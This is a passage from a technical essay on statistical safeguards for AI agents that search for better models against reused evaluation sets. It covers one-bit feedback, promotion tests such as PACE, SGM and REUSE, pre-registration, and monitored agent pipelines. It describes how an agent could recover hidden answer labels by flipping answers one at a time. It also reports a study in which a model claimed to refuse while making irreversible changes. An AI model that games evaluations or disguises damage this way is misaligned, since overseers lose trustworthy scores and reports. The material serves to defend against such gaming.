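Bertran and colleagues obtained narrower intervals because they had more items and fewer rounds. They allowed 50 rounds and seven improvements, and had 5,000 to 50,000 validation items for each of five classification tasks. The half-widths ranged from about 0.6 to 2.5 points. On CIFAR-10, where the final model scored about 94% on 5,000 images, the simple bound was 4.7 points either way. The binomial version reduced this to 2.5 points below the score and 2.0 above. On ImageNet, at 66% accuracy, the binomial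 version reduced the half-width only from 2.1 to 2.0 points.

The intervals hold for all the improvements at once, so two that don't overlap show that the later model is better. At 50% accuracy in the running example, the seventh model would have to lead the first by about 12.6 points. Few runs would make that much progress, and the sequestered test set measures it more precisely. If the developer pooled all 4,000 items and used them only for one-bit replies, the interval at the seventh improvement would have a half-width of 6.2 points. Setting aside 2,000 items for one final score gives a half-width of 3.0 points by the same inequality. One-bit replies are more useful for protecting the search itself, or for a developer who needs valid figures before the run ends.

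### What can still get through

The guarantee limits how far the score can be from the true value, but luck can still inflate the score. If all 200 candidates are equally good and independent, the one-bit scorer will still pick the luckiest, whose score will be about 3.1 points too high. The mechanism prevents the agent from using many scores to produce much larger errors.

Chance alone could also use up most of the seven allowed improvements, because 200 equally good, independent candidates produce about six record scores on average. Requiring each new score to beat the previous best by a margin, as the Ladder does, would help, and the bound would still hold because each reply would still be a single bit.

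If the agent can submit answers to yes/no questions directly and improvements are unlimited, it can also recover the correct answers from one-bit replies, by flipping one answer at a time and checking whether the reply is "better" or "not better". With a cap of seven improvements, the baseline counts as one, so the run ends after six successful changes, which raise the score by only 0.3 points. Requiring a margin of half a point would defeat this approach from the start, since a single answer is worth 0.05 points.

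The calculation covers only what the agent learns from the replies. Bertran and colleagues warn that an agent may have memorised validation items during its own training, or may load a pretrained model that has seen them, so they banned pretrained models on tasks such as ImageNet. A developer who starts from a pretrained 4-billion-parameter model can't ban them, and has to assume that the base model never saw the search items. Error messages can also give the agent information if they vary with the items, and a developer can do the same by reading the hidden scores halfway through and then giving the agent new instructions.

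The developer must fix the limits on rounds and improvements before the run, because choosing them afterwards to fit what happened would make the interval look narrower than it is. An agent restarted with its old notes should get only what remains of its old allowance, because those notes contain the earlier replies.

### What the agent loses

Bertran and colleagues tested whether one-bit replies worsen an agent's results by running each of their eight tasks three times under each of two conditions. The agent saw full validation scores in one condition and only "better" or "not better" in the other, with everything else the same. In all eight tasks, the agents with one-bit replies matched or slightly exceeded the others on holdout data that neither group had seen. Three runs per condition are too few to show that less feedback improves results, but they make a large loss unlikely on tasks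 like these.

Coarse feedback suited these agents because they often chose between quite different strategies. When a change adds 5 points, telling the agent only that its score improved is nearly as useful as giving it the exact figure.

Other tasks offer many small gains. Suppose 40 edits to a training recipe would each add 0.2 points, for a total of 8, and each edit changes the outcome on 5% of the 2,000 items. The standard error of each comparison is 0.5 points, so about a third of these useful edits would get the reply "not better". An agent with full scores could see that an edit had missed by only 0.1 points and retry it in combination with others, but an agent with one-bit replies can't tell that edit from one that ruined the model.

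The cap on improvements limits the agent even more here. After the baseline, the agent could make only six more improvements before the run ended, for an expected real gain of about 1.2 of the possible 8 points. Raising the cap to 41 would leave room for all the edits, but the half-width at the last improvement would be about 16 points. The eight datasets provide no evidence about this case, and late rounds of tuning a language model may well resemble it.

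A developer can reduce the loss by restricting only the replies from the search set. The agent could still get full scores on practice items held out from its training data, and study its mistakes there without limit. It would use the practice items to find and combine small edits, then submit the combination to the search set for a one-bit reply. Ten edits worth 0.2 points each would be tested as a single 2-point change. If together they changed the results on 20% of the items, the standard error would be about 1 point, and the scorer would detect the improvement about 98% of the time.

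## Deciding which changes to accept during the search

A one-bit scorer returns "better" whenever a candidate sets a new record, but on 2,000 items a new record can easily be luck. The developer can require stronger evidence before promoting a candidate. How much stronger depends on the number of decisions in the run and how much each candidate depends on the scorer's earlier outputs. Medical statisticians solved a simpler version of this problem for clinical trials.

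### Interim analyses in clinical trials

Suppose a trial compares a drug with a placebo and the drug does nothing. If the statisticians run one test at the end at the 5% level, they will wrongly find an effect 5% of the time. If they instead test five times, adding another fifth of the patients each time, and stop at the first significant result, the error rate rises to 14.2%. The rate would be 22.6% if each analysis used different patients, but each one includes everyone from the earlier analyses, so the results tend to agree.

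Group-sequential designs bring the total false-positive rate back to 5% by requiring stronger evidence at each analysis than a single test would. Stuart Pocock's design uses the same strict threshold every time, a p-value below 1.6% for five analyses. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's design requires very strong evidence early on but ends with a threshold close to the ordinary 5%, so a trial that runs to completion loses very little statistical power.

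Both designs fix the number and timing of the analyses in advance, but data monitoring committees don't always meet on schedule. In 1983, Gordon Lan and David DeMets removed this restriction with alpha spending, where alpha is the total error probability the trial allows. The designers choose a curve that starts at zero and reaches 5% when all the data are in. At each analysis, the statistician calculates how much the curve has risen since the last one, then sets the new threshold so that a useless drug has exactly that probability of crossing a threshold for the first time. An extra meeting divides the remaining allowance into smaller parts, so the total stays at 5%.

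The table shows five equally spaced analyses, with a spending curve that imitates O'Brien and Fleming's design.

| Analysis | False-positive rate so far, testing at 5% each time | Pocock's threshold | Alpha spent so far | Threshold under alpha spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 1.6% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 1.6% | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 12.6% | 1.6% | 2.4% | 2.2% |
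| 5 | 14.2% | 1.6% | 5.0% | 4.2% |

The timing must not depend on the results. A committee that adds a meeting because the drug looks promising weakens the guarantee.

### What differs in an agent's loop

A clinical trial tests one drug on a growing number of patients, whereas an agent tests a different model each round on the same 2,000 items, so waiting brings no new evidence. The agent also designs each candidate in response to earlier feedback, while the trial's drug stays the same whatever the interim results show.

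The number of tests is also much larger. If 200 candidates are exactly as good as the models they would replace, a separate 5% test for each will accept about ten. A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% equally among the tests, leaving 0.025% for each. The correction accounts for the number of tests but not for the agent's adaptation.

### Comparing two models on the same items

When two models answer the same items, only the items on which they disagree affect the comparison. Suppose a candidate and the current model disagree on 400 of the 2,000 items. The candidate passes 220 of these and the current model passes the other 180, so the candidate scores 2 percentage points higher.

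If the models are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin flip. The p-value is then the chance of at least 220 heads in 400 flips, which is 2.6%. With *M* disagreements and *n*₊ wins for the candidate, the general formula is

*p* = P(Bin(*M*, ½) ≥ *n*₊).

This is the exact sign test, closely related to McNemar's test. Treating the two scores as separate samples would give a p-value of about 10% from the same data. The paired test is most sensitive when disagreements are rare. If the same 2-point lead came from 70 wins and 30 losses, the p-value would be 0.004%.

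### Testing by betting

The sign test requires a sample size fixed in advance. An anytime-valid test keeps its error rate no matter when the developer stops, so the developer can accept a clearly better candidate after testing it on only a few items. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses such a test for deciding which candidates to promote.

PACE treats the comparison as a betting game. It starts with a stake of 1 and goes through the items one at a time, skipping those on which the models agree. At each disagreement, it bets a fraction *λ* of its current wealth *E* that the candidate will win:

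- If the candidate wins, *E* becomes *E*(1 + *λ*).
- If it loses, *E* becomes *E*(1 − *λ*).
- If *E* reaches 20, PACE promotes the candidate. If the items run out first, it rejects it.

When the candidate is no better, the game is at best fair, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching 20 times the stake is at most 1 in 20. If more than 1 in 20 players reached that level and stopped, the players' average wealth would exceed the stake, which is impossible in a fair game.

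With *λ* = 0.5, the default in *PACE*, eight straight wins are enough, but the test is less sensitive to small gains. For the candidate with 220 wins and 180 losses, even the best fixed fraction in hindsight, 10%, would finish with only 7.4 times the stake. The default fraction is much too large for this case because wealth tends to shrink unless the candidate wins more than 63% of the disagreements, a gain of 5.2 points at 20% disagreement. A weaker candidate can pass only if it has a lucky streak early on.

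ZayxShawn tested PACE on small language models that revised their own prompts. The tests reused 40 problems to decide which changes to accept and used 120 others to check those decisions. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it brought a large gain. A greedy rule, which keeps any change that raises the score, accepted about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no improvement on the 120 other problems. PACE accepted only the removal of the harmful instruction. When no large gain was available and the models' answers varied at random, the greedy rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run and PACE accepted fewer than one.

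An ordinary paired test with a fixed sample size did nearly as well in both experiments, so most of the benefit came from requiring evidence before accepting a change rather than from the betting. The planted gains were very large, at 57 to 74 points. With a milder handicap, worth about 18 points, PACE recovered 14 points.

PACE limits the chance of accepting any one bad candidate to 5%. Across 200 candidates that are only as good as the current version, it could still wrongly accept up to ten on average. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the guarantee doesn't cover a whole run and treats the effect of reusing the items as an empirical question.

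### Limiting errors over the whole run

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, control the chance of making even one false promotion in the entire run. The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Their version (SGM) replaces the proof with a statistical test. If the total error allowance is *δ*, the *k*-th test can receive

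*α*ₖ = *δ*/[*k*(*k* + 1)].

The fractions 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1, so the total never exceeds *δ* however long the run lasts. With *δ* = 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the tenth 0.045% and the 200th 0.00012%. This schedule doesn't require knowing the number of tests in advance, although *PACE* dismisses alpha spending on the grounds that it does.

The proof requires every test to be valid given everything that happened before it. A test on new items, drawn after the agent has fixed the candidate, meets this requirement. A developer with a fixed pool can instead draw a new random sample from the pool for each test, but the guarantee then covers only accuracy on that pool. This would not help in the running example, because redrawing from the 2,000 search items could show only that a candidate is better on those 2,000 items, which the developer can find out by scoring them all.

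Wu and colleagues demonstrated the method on an image classifier with a pool of 49,968 images and 25,000 draws per test. The first candidate was 11.9 points better and passed. The second had gained 0.43 points on the development data, but in the test it won 401 disagreements with the current model and lost 405, so SGM rejected it. On separate images it was only 0.04 points better than the current model, so rejecting it lost little accuracy.

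Strict control can also lead a search to reject real improvements. In one simulated setting, the candidate won 55% of comparisons, and each test could use at most 512 comparisons. The tenth test accepted this real improvement only 4.6% of the time, and no test at the same error level could have accepted it more than 14.6% of the time. Across four simulated settings, SGM made fewer false promotions than testing each candidate separately at the 5% level, but it always ended with a worse system. Almost all the false promotions it avoided were of changes with no effect, which do no direct harm. The revised paper no longer counts some results on CIFAR-10 and a lunar-landing task as certified, because the bounds in the original charts didn't support them.

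A developer who can tolerate some mistakes can limit the *share* of accepted changes that are bad. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents a method called TRUST that does this. The allowance for error in the next test grows with each accepted change, since one more mistake matters less among many accepted changes. TRUST also ignores losses smaller than a chosen tolerance.

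A comparison of several rules on question answering and coding used 200 validation items and 30 rounds per run. On average, 45.6% of the changes accepted by the greedy rule did not improve results on test data, compared with 2.8% for TRUST. The final gains were closer, at 23.6 points for the greedy rule and 24.8 for TRUST. Two versions of SGM accepted a combined total of three changes across all runs.

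TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With the experiment's settings, it guarantees only that an expected 30% or less of accepted changes lose 10 points or more. It also depends on a correction for reused items, and Gao and colleagues have no method for working out how large that correction should be.

### Correcting the winner's score

Promotion tests don't correct the winner's score, which is still likely to be too high, a bias statisticians call the winner's curse. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses it with a method called SIREN, which starts after the developer has finished the search and frozen a shortlist.

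SIREN needs a pool of items that the search didn't use. It randomly splits the pool in half, uses one half to weight the shortlisted candidates, and scores the weighted mixture on the other half. It repeats this ten times and averages the results. The confidence interval accounts for uncertainty in both the scores and the weights. SIREN therefore controls error in the reported figure, but it does not protect against false promotions during the search.

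In tests on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the winner's own score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, depending on the subject and search method. The reference is close to the average of the whole shortlist, because at the setting Zhang and colleagues used, a candidate that scores 10 points higher than another gets only about 11% more weight. A winner that really is better than the others will therefore also exceed the reference, so not all of the gap is luck. They acknowledge that these gaps mix estimation error with differences between reporting rules.

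The developer in the running example can avoid the problem by sending one final model to the custodian. SIREN is more useful when a developer must use the same fresh items both to choose among several finalists and to produce the published score.

### REUSE: counting the possible histories

REUSE, the method that Sun and colleagues propose, gives a whole-run guarantee even when every test uses the same items. With probability at least 95%, every promotion in the run is a real improvement. It makes two assumptions:

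- **An independent evaluation set.** Somebody draws the items at random, independently of the starting model, the development data and the agent's random choices.
- **Decision-only feedback.** The agent learns about the items only through promotion decisions. It never sees scores or results on individual items, though it may use its development data freely.

In each round, REUSE applies the exact sign test to every candidate. If several pass, it promotes the one with the largest lead. The error allowance for each comparison in round *t*, after *p* promotions and with *K* candidates per round, is

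*δ*(*t*, *p*) = *α* · *w*ₜ · *v*ₚ / [C(*t* − 1, *p*) · *K*^(*p*+1)],

where *w*ₜ = 1/[*t*(*t* + 1)] and *v*ₚ = 1/[(*p* + 1)(*p* + 2)]. Half of the allowance goes to the promotion test. The other half pays for a lower bound on the size of the gain.

The weights *w*ₜ divide the total error among the rounds, on the same schedule as SGM, and the weights *v*ₚ divide it among the possible numbers of promotions. The denominator accounts for the agent's adaptation. Before round *t*, the *p* promotions could have fallen in any of C(*t* − 1, *p*) sets of rounds, and each could have gone to any of *K* candidates, so there are C(*t* − 1, *p*) · *K*^*p* possible histories. One more factor of *K* covers the candidates in the current round.

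As with one-bit replies, each history leads to one current model and one set of new candidates, so the sign test is valid for each comparison. REUSE makes the total error small enough to cover all of them, including the many that never take place:

Σₜ Σₚ C(*t* − 1, *p*) · *K*^*p* · *K* · *δ*(*t*, *p*) = *α* Σₜ *w*ₜ Σₚ *v*ₚ ≤ *α*.

With eight candidates per round, there are about 9.4 million possible histories by round 50 after three promotions, and the threshold for promotion rises to account for them. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of threshold rules, an agent that sees only the decisions can force a false promotion if the threshold rises much more slowly than this. Requiring so much evidence may still seem excessive for an agent that isn't trying to exploit the replies.

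### The Covertype experiment

The 200-round runs described earlier, which promoted the best of up to eight candidates, were part of a larger comparison. Sun and colleagues had a language model propose changes to a small classifier for Covertype, a dataset for predicting the type of forest on a plot of land. They ran each acceptance rule 30 times with 2,000 evaluation items and 30 times with 10,000. They called a promotion false if it brought no gain on 50,000 separate examples.

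| Rule | Items | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight | 2,000 | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| 5% test per candidate | 2,000 | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 points |
| Bonferroni | 2,000 | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 2,000 | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points |
| Best of eight | 10,000 | 14.2 | 71 | 7.19 points |
| 5% test per candidate | 10,000 | 8.1 | 3 | 7.23 points |
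| Bonferroni | 10,000 | 6.5 | 0 | 6.90 points |
| REUSE | 10,000 | 5.9 | 0 | 7.19 points |

Picking the best of eight produced 75 false promotions out of 390 with 2,000 items, and using 10,000 items hardly reduced the number. REUSE made none in its 60 runs, as its guarantee would suggest, but 60 runs are too few to rule out a failure rate below about 5%.

The Bonferroni rule divided its 5% significance level among 1,600 possible comparisons, which left 0.003% for each. With 2,000 items, it promoted nothing in ten of the 30 runs. REUSE did much better, which seems odd at first sight because its correction has to cover adaptation as well as the number of tests.

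How the agent used its development data mostly explains this. Under REUSE, the agent built up a draft on 20,000 development examples and submitted the draft only when it did clearly better on them. In ten further runs, it submitted about four candidates per run to the evaluation set, whereas the other rules tested up to eight in every round. Sun and colleagues also ran a version of REUSE that tested one candidate in every round. It made 1.0 promotions per run with 2,000 items and 3.3 with 10,000, both fewer than Bonferroni.

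So the similar final gains show that a developer can combine a large development set with a strict final test, but not that counting histories has no downside. Bonferroni correction led to no false promotions, which suggests that this agent's adaptation did little damage once the tests were strict, but the correction has no guarantee against an agent that adapts more aggressively.

The test mattered when screening was poor. With only 500 development examples, 10,000 evaluation items and a looser screen, REUSE rejected all nine submitted candidates that brought no gain. Without the test, the same process falsely promoted six candidates in ten runs, though the final gains were similar with and without it.

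REUSE can also certify a minimum total improvement from the reused items alone. When the final model was compared directly with the starting model on 2,000 items, the certified minimum averaged 3.1 points, and the real gain was about 7.

### The smallest gain the running example can detect

Suppose the agent in the running example submits one candidate per round, and each disagrees with the current model on 20% of the 2,000 items. Sun and colleagues give an approximate formula for the smallest true gain that REUSE can reliably detect:

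Δ = √(2*d* · ln(2/*δ*) / *n*),

where *d* is the disagreement rate and *n* the number of items. In round 1, *δ* is 0.05 × ½ × ½ = 0.0125, so ln(2/*δ*) = 5.08 and Δ = 3.2 points. In round 50, after three promotions, there are C(49, 3) = 18,424 possible histories. The allowance falls to about 1 in 19 billion, ln(2/*δ*) rises to 24.4, and Δ is 7.0 points.

| Round | Promotions so far | Possible histories | Error allowance | Smallest detectable gain |
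|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 in 80 | 3.2 points |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 1 in 119,000 | 5.0 points |
| 50 | 0 | 1 | 1 in 102,000 | 4.9 points |
| 50 | 3 | 18,424 | 1 in 19 billion | 7.0 points |
| 200 | 3 | 1.3 million | 1 in 21 trillion | 7.9 points |

A candidate whose true gain equals the value in the table would pass roughly 70% of the time, so these values are not sharp limits. With exactly 400 disagreements, a candidate needs 226 wins to pass the sign test in round 1, a lead of 2.6 points, and 266 wins in round 50, a lead of 6.6 points.

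Early gains can be this large. The first promotion in the image experiment by Wu and colleagues added almost 12 points, and the published PostTrainBench log includes a jump of 8.6 points after one round of training. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) reports that a suite of additions helped a coding agent solve four more tasks out of 52 with one model and five more with another, or about 8 and 10 points. But those gains are the combined effect of several mechanisms, and the test was very small. Even if the agent had gained four tasks and lost none, the p-value would be 6%.

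Later gains are usually much smaller. In the Covertype runs, picking the best of eight gained about 7 points over 13 promotions, or roughly half a point each. An agent that has already made three real improvements is unlikely to find a change worth 7 points in round 50. If the agent tests every small edit, REUSE will probably reject nearly all of them after the first few rounds.

### More items, fewer tests or a fresh set

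The smallest detectable gain shrinks with the square root of the number of items. In round 50, after three promotions, the developer would need about 24,000 items to detect a 2-point gain and about 97,000 to detect a 1-point gain. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar limit for agents that rewrite their own prompts and tools. As performance approaches its maximum, the remaining gains get smaller, and confirming them can take more and more testing.

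Submitting fewer candidates reduces the number of items needed to detect a gain. If the agent screens its ideas on practice items, as in the Covertype experiment, only its submissions count toward the round number in the formula. On the fourth submission after three promotions, the smallest detectable gain is 4.4 points instead of 7.0, and detecting 2 points takes about 9,700 items. Bundling small edits also helps, but with 2,000 items, the 2-point bundle described earlier would pass as a first submission only about a quarter of the time.

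The developer could also bring in a fresh set after every promotion. The agent has then received only rejections from the current set, so there is only one possible history to cover. With four sets of 2,000 items, enough for three promotions and the search for a fourth, the smallest detectable gain in round 50 would be about 4.8 points. Pooling all 8,000 items into one reused set would reduce it to 3.5, as long as the agent learns nothing except the decisions. Fresh sets are safer if the developer doubts that, because items the agent has managed to read stop mattering once the custodian replaces them.

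Strict promotion tests aren't always worth using. On Covertype, the careless rule ended within 0.02 points of REUSE. A developer who wants only a good final model, and has a few thousand search items, can let the agent promote freely and rely on one sequestered score at the end. With 40 or 200 items, a paired test for each candidate is a sensible minimum. The whole-run guarantee is worth having when the developer will reuse the individual changes elsewhere, or when each promoted model is deployed before the next round.

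## Registering the run before it starts

A cap on improvements or a threshold for promotion protects a result only if the developer sets it before the run. A developer who sets it after seeing the scores, or who compares five finished models and then decides which one to report, brings back the selection the rule was meant to control. Pre-registration guards against this with a time-stamped record, made before anyone has seen results, of what a study will measure, how often, and how the researchers will analyse the data.

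### What registration changed in clinical trials

A trial of a heart drug may record deaths, heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure and many other outcomes. If investigators test a useless drug on 20 independent outcomes at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. On ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry that opened in 2000, investigators name a primary outcome in advance so they can't choose the most flattering one later.

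*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) looked for an effect of registration in 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, only two (8%) did. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, were registered before publication.

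Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been able to pick the outcome afterwards, between 12 and 14 of the 25 (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, which is close to the old rate.

All the later trials in this sample were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin rule out some other explanations. For example, the share of trials that used a placebo hardly changed. But ordinary heart care had improved, so a new treatment had less to add. The Institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin warn against concluding that registration caused the change. Their tables show that 18 of the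 25 later trials had received their first funding before 2000, so these trials must have registered partway through. Registration can't have affected how they began, though it could still have determined which outcome they reported.

Researchers don't always report registered trials as planned. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) compared every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in 2015 with its protocol or registry entry. Changes that a paper declared counted as correct. Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that needed correcting. The trials correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new.

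Of the 756 discrepancies, 23 involved planned primary outcomes, 368 involved planned secondary outcomes, and the rest were undeclared new outcomes. The project didn't measure how often switching outcomes turned a failure into a success. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review that found eight studies of that question. In those studies, switching favoured significant results in about half the trials.

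Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals rejected every one they received. Registration had made the switches detectable, but someone still had to spend one to seven hours checking each trial, and editors had to act on the findings.

### Mixed evidence from psychology

Some psychology journals go further and offer registered reports, in which peer reviewers assess the plan and the journal decides whether to publish before the results are known. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 standard papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

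The two groups weren't matched by topic, and researchers may prefer registered reports for hypotheses they doubt. Weak experiments could also produce more null results, but there is some evidence against that explanation. The review article *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 standard papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports as more rigorous and no less novel.

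Pre-registration without the journal's early decision may do much less. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) paired 193 pre-registered studies with 193 unregistered ones on related topics, excluding registered reports. The pre-registered studies had larger samples, but they did not have a lower share of positive results or smaller effects. So a good part of the gap that Scheel and colleagues found may come from the journals' commitment to publish whatever the result. A developer can copy that commitment by having the custodian publish the final score even if the agent's model is no better than the base model.

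### A registration that didn't cover the result

In *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues (2024) reported on 16 new findings from four laboratories. They credited the high replication rate to rigorous practices, including pre-registration, and said they had pre-registered the analyses behind that rate.

Bak-Coleman and Devezer (2024) pointed out in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* that the registered plan was to test for a "decline effect", the idea that studying a phenomenon might make it shrink. The researchers found no such effect and put most of those results in the supplement. The published article was instead about replicability, which they measured in ways the plan hadn't specified.

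Dated files made this possible to check. The blog post *of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023) reports that an analysis plan from 2018 in the project's online archive matched only an appendix. The code for the paper's main results was added about a year after the last plan. The journal retracted the article in September 2024, after an investigation of more than seven months. The retraction notice, quoted in Jessica's *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024), cites a "lack of preregistration for measures and analyses supporting the titular claim". Jessica, who reviewed the paper for the investigation, also looked for the pilot studies' registrations and found only a handful.

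The paper had passed peer review, and its authors included the head of the Center for Open Science, which promotes pre-registration. Even when experts describe a study as pre-registered, a reader therefore has to open the registration and check that it contains the analysis behind the headline result.

### How to register a search

One objection to registering the run is that nobody can list an agent's 200 candidates in advance. The search is exploratory, and the developer runs it hoping the agent will produce something unexpected.

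The developer can instead register the procedure and one final test of whether the final model passes more items than the base model. This test works whatever the final model turns out to be. The agent can try anything the rules allow during the search. Any findings about individual changes from its log are exploratory, and the developer can test the interesting ones in a new run.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, similarly allows for designs that change as results come in. Researchers can register a decision rule for each stage, such as switching to harder items if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%.

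Another objection, from the economist John Horton and colleagues, is that registration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments are the easiest to repeat until the researcher likes the answer. A simulation in Vaccaro's paper tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency for a number mentioned earlier to pull an estimate towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices, the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could have reported whichever result they wanted, with several models appearing to agree.

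Here is how a developer might fill in a registration for the running example:

| Item | Registered entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The final model has a higher pass rate than the base model on items from this source. |
| Primary metric | The difference between their pass rates on the 2,000 sequestered items, with a 95% confidence interval and a two-sided sign test at the 5% level. |
| Secondary metrics | The optimism gap. The average sequestered score of three more models trained with the final recipe and seeds 1001 to 1003. |
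| Agent | The exact model version, instructions and tools, archived word for word. |
| Earlier work | Two pilot runs of ten rounds each on 300 practice items. No earlier run used the search set or the sequestered test set. |
| Evaluation budget | 200 scores on the search set after the base model's. One sequestered score each for the base model, the final model and the three retrained models. |
| Feedback rule | The agent sees each candidate's overall search score but no results for single items. It sees no sequestered scores. |
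| Acceptance rule | Promote a candidate if it beats the current model on the search set in a one-sided sign test at the 5% level. |
| Seeds and re-runs | The seed is the round number. Repeating a recipe with a new seed uses up a round. The log reports the average of the repeats, and a repeat can't be promoted. |
| Permitted data | Datasets in the custodian's library, and text the agent writes, after the custodian has compared it with both test sets. No benchmark items, reworded items or imitations of the benchmark's format. |
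| Stopping rule | Stop after 200 rounds or 14 days, whichever comes first, regardless of the scores. |
| Reported candidate | The current model when the run stops. |
| Exclusions | An unreadable answer counts as a fail. A crashed round counts as a round. The custodian may drop an item only because its answer key is wrong, must do so before scoring any model on it, and drops it for all models. |
| Deviations | The developer records each one with its date and reason, and publishes the full list. If the agent obtained any sequestered items, the final score no longer counts as a test of the claim. |

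To pass the final test, the final model must show a fairly clear improvement. For example, if the two models disagree on 400 of the 2,000 sequestered items, the final model must win at least 221 of them, a lead of 2.1 percentage points.

The acceptance rule is looser and could let through about ten useless changes over 200 rounds. That is acceptable here because the registered claim is only about the final model. To claim that each promoted change works, a developer would have to register one of the stricter rules, such as REUSE, along with the feedback limits it requires.

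The three extra training runs measure the recipe separately from the final model. Suppose the final model scores 53% on the sequestered items, and the retrained models average 51.5%. The developer can still say that the final model passes about 53% of such items. But anyone who trains a new model with the recipe should expect a score closer to 51.5%, because the search may have kept a model whose quality came partly from a good seed.

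The entries on the agent and on earlier work come from Vaccaro's template. Researchers who use it must give the exact model version and the full text of every prompt, because small changes in wording can alter the results. They must also report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, since someone could try many and register only the version that worked. They separate confirmatory from exploratory analyses, state how they will treat refused or malformed answers, and confirm that data collection hasn't begun. Vaccaro acknowledges that a dishonest researcher can lie about any of this, but argues that a record makes lying riskier.

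Vaccaro wrote the template for behavioural experiments in which AI agents are the subjects and a human researcher makes the choices. In the running example, the agent makes most of the choices, so the registration also needs to specify what the agent learns after each round and which candidates it may keep.

### When the plan meets the data

*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) reports a registered study of how often AI agents do irreversible damage in a simulated company database. Before three held-out models were run, Khurdi's plan set conditions for keeping or dropping each claim. Khurdi had hoped to show that agents in general disguise damage as refusal by saying they won't make a change while making it. One development model did this in 12 of 16 runs on one task. But the two held-out models chosen in the plan to test this claim mostly did their damage openly, so Khurdi dropped it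 as a general finding under the registered conditions.

Another condition turned out to be ambiguous. It required the "pooled" rate at which a single test run misses damage to exceed 0.5. The rate was 0.575 when every pair of model and task had equal weight, but 0.494 when pairs were weighted by their number of damage events. Khurdi used the first reading and disclosed the second. Writing out the formula, or registering the analysis script and running it on dummy data, would have exposed the ambiguity in advance.

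The plan also required at least eight damage-producing pairs for that statistic, and the held-out models produced only five. Khurdi could have reached eight by adding weaker models, but instead reported the result as underpowered. Two held-out cells also had more failed runs than the plan allowed. Khurdi kept them, disclosed this, and gave the results with and without the one that affected the statistic. These disclosures let readers judge how much each departure matters.

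### Anthropic's August 2026 study

The closest working example of a registered search comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to train small open models, with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

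For each behaviour, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then proposed and tested methods in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing a forum and a leaderboard. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. On each of three to five benchmarks, a method was scored by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result, and its overall score was the geometric mean of these. A method scored zero overall if any benchmark showed no improvement.

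Each method went through the following steps:

1. The agent wrote a short paper describing the method, its motivation, the training data and the settings, but no results.
2. A monitor read the code. It rejected methods that used benchmark data, and those that took training data from the agent itself or from a larger model.
3. Another monitor compared the paper with the code, and rejected the method if they differed materially or if the paper left out something a reader would need to repeat the work.
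4. The system froze the paper under a permanent identifier and tied the approval to that exact code. Any edit required a new approval, and the evaluator refused to score unapproved code.
5. The agent trained the model and sent the weights to the evaluator, which returned benchmark scores and a pass or fail for general capability.
6. The system posted the result with the original paper, word for word.

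Freezing the paper before the score is revealed stops an agent from inventing a rationale after seeing the result. The agents had no permission to read the held-out data, which was stored in a separate user account on the machine. Because they submitted models instead of answers, they also couldn't recover labels by flipping one answer at a time and checking how the score changed.

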